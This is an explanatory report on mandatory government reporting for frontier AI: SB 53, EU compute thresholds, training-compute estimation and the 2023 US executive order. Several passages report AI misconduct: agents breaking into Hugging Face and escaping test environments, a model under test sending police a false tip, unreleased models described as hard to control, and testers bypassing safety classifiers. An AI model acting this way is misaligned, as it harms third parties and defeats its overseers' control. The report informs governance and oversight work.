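# Mandatory government reporting for large AI systems: the case for and against

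## What companies would report, and why it is disputed

Mandatory government reporting for large AI systems requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to tell the government what they are training, what dangers they have found, what they are doing about those dangers and what has gone wrong. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws. The United States government imposed a version by executive order in 2023 and later dropped it. Supporters think governments need at least this much information to act sensibly when only a handful of firms have inside knowledge of the technology. Opponents doubt that the reports will be worth their cost, or fear what a government will do with them.

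The models at issue are general-purpose, meaning that a single model can write software, summarise documents and operate a computer. A developer trains such a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and correcting the numbers whenever the output is wrong. The developer does not program the model's abilities by hand, so it has to test the model to find out what it can do. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Most laws identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

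Few organisations can afford to build a leading AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for governments, put the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars and found that training costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Nearly two thirds of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and about a quarter from China. California's law defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a frontier model or has begun to. The law's heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

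A government could learn about a frontier model during training, when internal use begins, at release, or when an incident occurs. During training, the company already knows the size of the run and what it hopes to get from it. The American order of 2023 applied at this stage. Internal use begins when the developer starts using the model within the company, often well before any customer sees it. Release comes when outsiders can use the model. SB 53's term for this is "deploying", which excludes providing the model to a third party mainly for development or testing. An incident can happen at any stage, including during a test.

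Internal use is the least familiar of these. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why it differs from sale to customers. Staff often work with versions that comply with any request, because refusals hinder research. They may let the model read the company's private code, change experimental code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. A customer's chatbot can do none of this, even when it runs on the same model.

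Researchers disagree about what counts as internal use. Kwon and Casper limit the term to systems available only within the developing organisation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define it by task. They include any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. Under Kwon and Casper's definition, a company that lets a publicly available model rewrite its training code would not have to report this as internal use.

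### Four separate duties

In political argument the word "reporting" covers at least four obligations, which differ a good deal in what they ask of a company.

- A confidential report goes to an agency and stays there. Under SB 53 a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
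- Public disclosure puts information where anyone can read it. The same law makes the company publish a safety framework, its written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks.
- Submission for government testing gives officials access to the model itself. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, regulators could request a model's code, data and weights.
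- Licensing forbids a company to train or release a model until the government approves, much as an American drug company may not sell a new medicine before the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

California's statute defines catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

Under a reporting or disclosure duty, the company still decides whether to release its model, though it may pay a penalty for filing late or filing false information. Under licensing, the state decides. Testing falls between the two, because officials who dislike what they find in a model may be reluctant to leave that decision to the company. Testing also reveals things the company does not know and so could not include in a written report. Charnock and colleagues cite a voluntary case in which Anthropic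 and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found several ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

A Californian developer may redact its public disclosures where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

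### The information gap

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues made an early and full case for reporting. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would have to report.

The case for reporting starts from the developer's private knowledge of its model. Bengio and colleagues point out that the company knows what data it used, what safety problems arose and how the model performed on internal tests. Universities cannot afford to rebuild the model and check. Once a product is on sale, outsiders can learn some of this from users' complaints, independent research, press coverage and competitors' comparisons. When a model is used only inside the company, they learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Specialists have the same problem. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of internal use, had very little information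 about how companies actually arrange it.

Companies do not always bear the consequences of their models' mistakes. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard in early October. The police criticised the delay. Any trouble the tip caused fell on them, while Anthropic held the records that explained it. Economists would call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have weaker reasons to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a firm which delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Legal liability might correct the incentive, but courts have not yet settled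 how far it extends.

An agency cannot judge whether a danger calls for action, or what action, if it does not know what companies have built. Kolt and colleagues cite as a warning the early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which omitted foundation models, the general-purpose models on which later systems are built. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Governments have solved this problem in other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial protocols before testing starts. A reporting duty is a milder solution because it gives the agency information without requiring it to decide anything yet.

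None of this shows that reporting has to be compulsory, and companies already publish a good deal voluntarily. Twelve issued or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The California Legislature acknowledged this practice in its law but found that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. Kolt and colleagues give another reason to require reporting. A company that admits to problems risks its reputation, and may hold back unless it knows its competitors must make the same admissions.

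The weakest premise of mandatory reporting is that developers can assess their own systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said in its own risk report that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. A government would want to know about that uncertainty, but the report cannot resolve it. A legal duty to disclose test results might even make matters worse, since Kolt and colleagues concede that it may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The agency receiving the reports also needs secure storage, technical skill, legal authority and independence, which governments will have to build up.

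### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do about AI whether or not they have good information. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this an "evidence dilemma", and the 2026 edition made it a central theme. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if it waits for firm evidence, the damage may already be done. The best systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Early rules can also become outdated. For example, developers now get better results partly by using more computation when a model runs, which a threshold based on training compute does not count.

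Reporting appeals to people on several sides because it looks like a way to act early without committing to much. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 this way. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. Later laws can build on that evidence. Officials will have a record to start from if the dangers turn out to be large, and the country will have spent money only on paperwork if they turn out to be small.

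That reasoning is persuasive up to a point, but a reporting duty is itself an early rule, because legislators have to decide who reports and what counts as an incident before they have any reports to guide them. If they choose a poor definition, an agency could receive no reports and wrongly assume that all is well. Verification is also the less developed half of the Californian scheme. Kwon and Casper note that the state receives summaries of internal risk assessments without the underlying test data, and they found no independent mechanism for checking the summaries. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought such schemes were too recent for anyone to know how useful they would be.

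### The objections

The six main complaints come from different opponents. Preparing reports takes money and skilled staff that a developer could use elsewhere, perhaps on safety. A threshold based on training compute or revenue may catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. An agency that receives reports before release may start to act as if developers needed its consent. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes investors and executives who were already asking for rules to replace ad hoc government decisions about access to frontier models. A company that writes its own report can omit or soften whatever would hurt it, which may make the report worthless. A duty to publish may violate the US constitution by compelling speech, and may reveal trade secrets to competitors. Large firms may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic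 unite against open models* (2026) attributes this suspicion to critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration.

The remedies conflict with one another. Officials with access to a model's weights could check a company's claims, but they would hold its most valuable secrets and be closer to deciding whether the model is released. Confidentiality protects those secrets but excludes independent researchers who might notice a false statement. Charnock and colleagues propose giving general summaries to the public and sensitive detail to regulators and trusted auditors, which helps only if the regulators can use the detail. Exempting small firms keeps costs down, but California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

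Candid reporting also carries legal risk for companies. Hoefer observes that a frank account of what failed, and of when the engineers knew, would be as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that report in good faith. It is hard to say how much accountability a government should give up in exchange for frankness, but the answer probably depends on how badly it needs the information.

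### Models that stay inside the company

Much of this debate developed around products, but by late 2026 the strongest models were inside the companies that made them, and some may never go on sale. In April, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release its Mythos model to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. By August the company had another model, "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful. Its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, and Axios found no plan to release it.

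Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources in November. The sources described unreleased models at both companies that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

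Which models get reported therefore depends on what triggers the duty. SB 53 requires a public transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, so a model used only inside the company does not require one. For such a model, the law still requires the company's general framework, the confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services, and a report to the same office of any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. However, the law limits the incident duty mostly to events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. By Kwon and Casper's reading, the federal bill of 2025 has a wider gap, because regulators could enforce it only against systems that a company releases.

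Models have also reached people outside the company during testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act with little human direction), and similar escapes from test environments at Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic found its cases by searching its test transcripts, missed one on the first pass, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. All four cases it described occurred in evaluations of a kind it regularly runs before release, when a reporting duty tied to release does not yet apply.

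## Which developers must report: compute and revenue thresholds

Legislators have mostly decided who must report by how much computation is used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each one addition or multiplication. The 2023 US executive order, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

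Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, it would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold and ten thousand to reach the Californian one. Developers reach these thresholds in months by running tens of thousands of chips at once.

### Estimating training compute

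For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backward through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more operations.

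Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European line and a little over a third of the American one.

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, accepts this formula and a second method based on hardware use. In the second method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours on H100 chips, whose peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of peak, the total is 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth more than the formula gives. The difference matters only for a model close to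 a threshold.

In some newer models, each token passes through only part of the network, and P then counts only the parameters used for each token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures for one such model, V3, in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24, which is below both compute thresholds.

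Outsiders can seldom repeat these calculations for the newest models, because most leading developers no longer publish the inputs. Researchers infer them from the size of a company's data centres, the length of a training run and remarks by executives. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large public database of models, that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 in April 2025 and two exceeded 10^26. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, had used about 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, exceeded 10^26. A year later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. These counts omit models that developers never release.

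### What goes into the count

A developer's compute total depends on which operations the law counts. The AI Act counts all the computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including the main training run (pre-training), later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the European Commission expects it to count the computation for all 100.

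Developers need not count safety tests towards the compute total, which is sensible because a company near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less. They may also leave out failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers. The most important exclusion is for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "parent". The parent's training does not count towards the smaller model's total.

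The Commission allows a 30% margin of error in compute estimates. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used almost 1.2 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold without knowing it.

Companies often build on models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, a model that its original developer later changes still counts as the same model. Another company that modifies it normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on a given amount of new data takes more compute.

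A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama without becoming responsible for the new version, although the same amount would put a model built from scratch at the systemic-risk threshold. If the company does not know the original training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP.

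The Commission says that few modifications yet reach the one-third compute threshold, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule is meant to capture changes that significantly alter a model's generality, capabilities or risk. Compute is a poor guide to such changes, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

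California's SB 53 also counts compute broadly, adding the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It has no equivalent of the one-third rule.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler gave the first full defence of compute thresholds, and timing is central to it. A government that wants to hear about a model during training needs a measure available by then. Test scores aren't available until there is a model to test, but a company that plans to use tens of thousands of chips for months has to calculate its compute in advance. The AI Act relies on this by requiring developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that they will cross the threshold. A study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed setting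 the time of notice as when the developer commits resources to pre-training.

Compute is also hard to game. A developer could tune a model to score badly on a particular test without making the product much worse, but cutting training compute while using the same methods produces a worse model. Cloud companies can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. This check is less useful for a company such as Google, which trains on its own chips.

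Training compute is only indirectly connected to danger. More compute reduces a model's errors in predicting text, in a regular pattern that researchers call a scaling law. Fewer errors usually mean greater ability, which makes misuse more dangerous and leads people to rely on the model for more important work. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is loose and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They want to use it only as a first filter. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results should determine which precautions the company must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

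Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small firms. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A well-funded start-up could afford the lower sum, which keeps falling because computing performance per dollar has been doubling roughly every two years. A fixed threshold therefore covers companies with smaller budgets over time.

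The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) examined a July draft of SB 53 that listed criteria for officials to apply to any future definition. A company should be able to tell before training whether the law covers it, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check it. It is hard to think of another measure that meets these criteria as well.

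### Where compute and danger come apart

In 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She doubted that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that the criticism lacked nuance about what thresholds are for, since a filter can be crude if it only selects models for a closer look. I think that is a fair answer for harmless models above the threshold, because their developers lose little beyond time and paperwork. It is much less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because they get no closer look.

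DeepSeek's R1 shows how large that error can be. DeepSeek made R1 from V3 in January 2025 with a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. R1 therefore used about a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, yet it was much better at mathematics and programming. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53 again in September 2025, it named R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, although R1 almost certainly does not meet the bill's own definition of one.

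Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, widens the gap. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of them written by a model with 405 billion parameters. Training the small model takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Generating the larger model's text adds about 8.1 × 10^23, since it requires only the forward step, at about two operations per parameter per token. The total is less than a sixth of the European threshold, even though the larger model exceeded it. California's SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below 10^26 operations.

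The original case for compute thresholds assumed that pre-training used far more computation than later training, an assumption that reinforcement learning has undermined. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also noted that improvements after pre-training could be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. If the AI Act had followed their recommendation, its count would have left out a large part of Grok 4's training. The Act's cumulative count includes reinforcement learning, but the scaling laws describe pre-training, so a total that combines the two is a less reliable guide to ability.

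The AI Act's total stops at deployment, so it also leaves out the computation used to run the model. A model that can reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times, might be harmless when run with little computation but dangerous with more, and the developer would report the same number in both cases.

Reporting thresholds can also miss dangerous specialised models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 partly because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The committee's September analysis describes how researchers in 2022 changed the objective of an AI system for designing medicines to reward toxicity. Within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Neither the European nor the Californian threshold would cover such a system at any size, because both apply only to general-purpose models. Heim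 and Koessler leave such cases to other laws.

That restriction does exclude many large but harmless models. The Commission's examples include models that only forecast the weather, play chess or transcribe speech. These are exempt from the rules for general-purpose models even at 10^24 FLOP, ten times the level at which the Commission normally starts to apply that label.

An ageing general-purpose model is a harder case. Llama 3.1 405B is still above the European threshold, although by late 2026 it is far behind the best systems and has been publicly downloadable for more than two years. Meta could argue that the model no longer matches the capabilities of the most advanced models, a standard that the European Commission expects to rise over time. Meta would have to supply the evidence, and its duties would not be suspended while the Commission considered it. Because the model came out before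 August 2025, Meta need not meet those duties in full until August 2027, when the model will be three years old.

### How many models will cross the lines

A fixed compute threshold will cover more models every year as chips improve and budgets grow. Kumar and Manning estimated how many in a forecast for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation.

Kumar and Manning first estimated growth in the total computation available for AI. Epoch AI's records implied growth of 6.3 times a year, while a separate analysis of chip production and spending implied 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced a central estimate of about 4.1 times a year. They assigned 40% of the computation in 2025 and 2026 to training publicly released models, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and research experiments.

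The forecast then divides the training computation among models of different sizes. The split was fairly steady from 2017 to 2023, with most of the computation going to the largest models. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest one. The forecast assumes this pattern will continue. It also varies the largest model's share, because a year dominated by one training run leaves less computation for other models.

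| Threshold | Public models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of reports an agency receives may differ from the number of models in the forecast. It could be lower because some of these models may never be available in Europe or the United States, and one company may release several. It could be higher because the database includes only notable models and the forecast leaves out modified versions. The direction is clearer than the exact figures, and an office set up to oversee 30 models may have to oversee five times as many.

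Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, the number of new models covered stays at 14 to 16 a year through 2028. That would be far easier to administer, but a model could drop out because a competitor had trained something bigger, even if the smaller model could still help someone make a weapon.

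Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher fixed threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international safety report, supported a revision. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that it had still not committed to a change.

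Heim and Koessler explain why it is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. More efficient training lets developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips push more small firms above the threshold, and experience may show that models just above it are safe, which are reasons to raise it. Raising it to 10^26 would ease the burden on Europe's smaller developers but leave models like R1 even further below the level that triggers scrutiny.

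### Revenue, spending and the company as a whole

California added a revenue test to reduce the burden on small firms. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a $100 million threshold to protect start-ups, and by September legislators had raised it to $500 million to address opponents' objections. A company that passes the 10^26 compute threshold but has less revenue than that still has reporting duties, but much lighter ones.

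Revenue is easy to check and a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford compliance staff, but it doesn't show how dangerous the company's models are. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Such a company could train a frontier model and stay in the lighter tier. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, which may be badly out of date for a fast-growing firm. A revenue test alone would cover supermarkets and banks, so it makes sense only alongside some test of what the company builds.

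A threshold based on spending on AI research and development would cover a rich start-up with no sales, but it might miss an efficient one. DeepSeek put the rental cost of V3's training at under $6 million, although that figure excluded earlier research and the company's total spending was certainly higher. A spending threshold would also need careful accounting rules to avoid covering a carmaker with a large budget for self-driving cars.

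Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments regulate the company instead of the model, and suggested research spending as one way to select companies. This approach suits risks that don't come from any single model, such as poor security or careless internal use. A covered company would stay covered when it distilled a new model or improved an old one through reinforcement learning, and officials would not have to decide whether each version was a new model. But harmless projects at a large laboratory may come under the same rules as its most dangerous one, and a small company with a single alarming model may not be covered.

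SB 53 already combines the two approaches. A single model above the compute threshold brings the company under the law, and a large developer's safety framework must cover all its frontier models. But the detailed reports cover only models above the threshold, so a covered company can release a powerful distilled model without reporting on it in detail.

A threshold could also be based on the number of users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. A user threshold suits harms such as bias, which grow with the number of people affected, but it would miss a model kept for internal use, such as Anthropic's "Model 2".

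Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments want to know. A threshold based on them would have covered R1 despite its modest training compute, and would probably now exempt Llama 3.1 405B. But a company has to run the tests before anyone can tell whether the law covers it, which is too late for a duty that begins during training. Developers also know far more than officials about how to get the best performance from their own models, and could choose not to try hard when testing them. Even an honest developer may run out of useful tests, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report showed.

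For these reasons, capability works better as a supplement to compute than as a replacement. The AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Officials could use that power on an openly released model like R1, which they can download and test, but they would have more trouble using it on a model they didn't know existed.

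California has no comparable power. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that provision. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year, beginning by 1 January 2027, on any changes to the definition, and it may propose criteria based on capability. Unless the Legislature changes the definition, a company that has never planned or begun a training run above 10^26 operations will owe no reports under SB 53, even if it builds the most capable model in the state.

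## The American reporting order of 2023 and its repeal

The first reporting duty for AI developers in the United States grew out of voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden hosted seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments, which the White House set out in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Among other things, the companies agreed to test their systems before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft and publish each system's capabilities and limits. They also agreed to share information with governments about managing risks, including attempts to get around safeguards.

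The commitments did not require companies to tell the government before training a larger model, and they set no penalty for breaking them. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The administration was already drafting an executive order. By the time Biden signed it on 30 October, 15 companies had made commitments, according to the White House's *Biden AI Exec Order* (2023).

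### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The order defined these as broadly applicable models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to perform such tasks, and it applied even if the developer had added safeguards.

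A company could not have applied that definition with any confidence before training. The order also set numerical lines, which would hold until Commerce wrote its own:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second.

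The reporting threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, so it could cover the small specialised models that the European and Californian thresholds exclude. It would still have missed the drug-design system that generated chemical warfare agents in 2022, because that system worked with chemical structures rather than biological data.

A cluster at the third threshold would contain about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and, at full speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Its owner had to report its location and total computing power whether or not anyone was training a model on it, so the government would have learned who could train a frontier model as well as who was doing so.

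Model developers had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights and how the weights were protected. A third requirement covered the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous flaws, and what developers had done in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on such tests, the results had to include any tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of tools to influence real or virtual events. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had not tested for a danger had no results to report.

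### One survey and a proposed rule

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the department's deadline. The survey went to companies BIS had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later the White House announced that it was compelling developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results", according to the law firm Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024).

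The public knows almost nothing about the companies' answers. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, found in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that the government had released no further details by mid-2024. BIS later gave the date of the survey but not how many companies replied or what their tests had found. The replies may also have been hard to compare. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard.

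In September 2024 BIS proposed to turn its one-time survey into a regular reporting requirement. The proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would require a company to email the bureau each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

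BIS also proposed changing the definition of a large cluster. The change would raise the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and drop the requirement that the machines be in one building. A separate survey would cover biological models.

The reporting duty began with training, so a company would have had to report a model meant only for its own staff on the same terms as a product.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that the survey would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time per quarter.

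Some supporters wanted the rule to require more. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked for fuller test results, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of chips. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) objected to any use of compute thresholds. BIS had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

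### A Korean War law applied to software

Congress had not passed a law on AI reporting, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress wrote during the Korean War to ensure that industry could supply the military. Title I lets the president prioritise government orders and allocate scarce materials, and Title III provides money to expand production. Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had mostly used section 705 to survey particular industries, and had last surveyed AI in 1994.

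Opponents attacked this legal basis almost immediately. *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), a Politico article, quotes Senator Mike Rounds as saying "There's not a national emergency" on AI. Twenty state attorneys general, led by Utah's, argued that the Act lets a president order the production of military materials but not supervise the development of a technology. Nancy Mace chaired a House subcommittee hearing in March 2024, which the House Oversight Committee published as *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), and asked what the order had to do with defence production. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, answered that the United States already led the world in AI and had no shortage for the Act to address. He said section 4.2 would produce only sensitive information for the government.

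The argument about emergencies is weak, because the Act's terms also cover peacetime. BIS answered Mace's question in its proposed rule. It said that the makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software were already using AI and would want to build the new models into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could supply such models and how reliable and secure they were. That is a real connection to defence production, although BIS took more than ten months to explain it.

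*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, makes a fuller case against the order. Mehra accepts that the wording of section 705 is broad, but argues that information collected under it must serve the Act's purpose of securing supplies for national defence. In Mehra's view, Biden wanted the reports because of vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias. The passages Mehra quotes as evidence come from the order's opening sections on general AI policy, not from section 4.2, which concerns weapons, hacking and stolen weights.

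Mehra also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read an unclear statute as granting powers of great economic or political significance. Requiring 5,000 hours of work does not seem to have great economic significance. Mehra says no dollar figures are readily available and does not mention the estimate BIS had published four months earlier.

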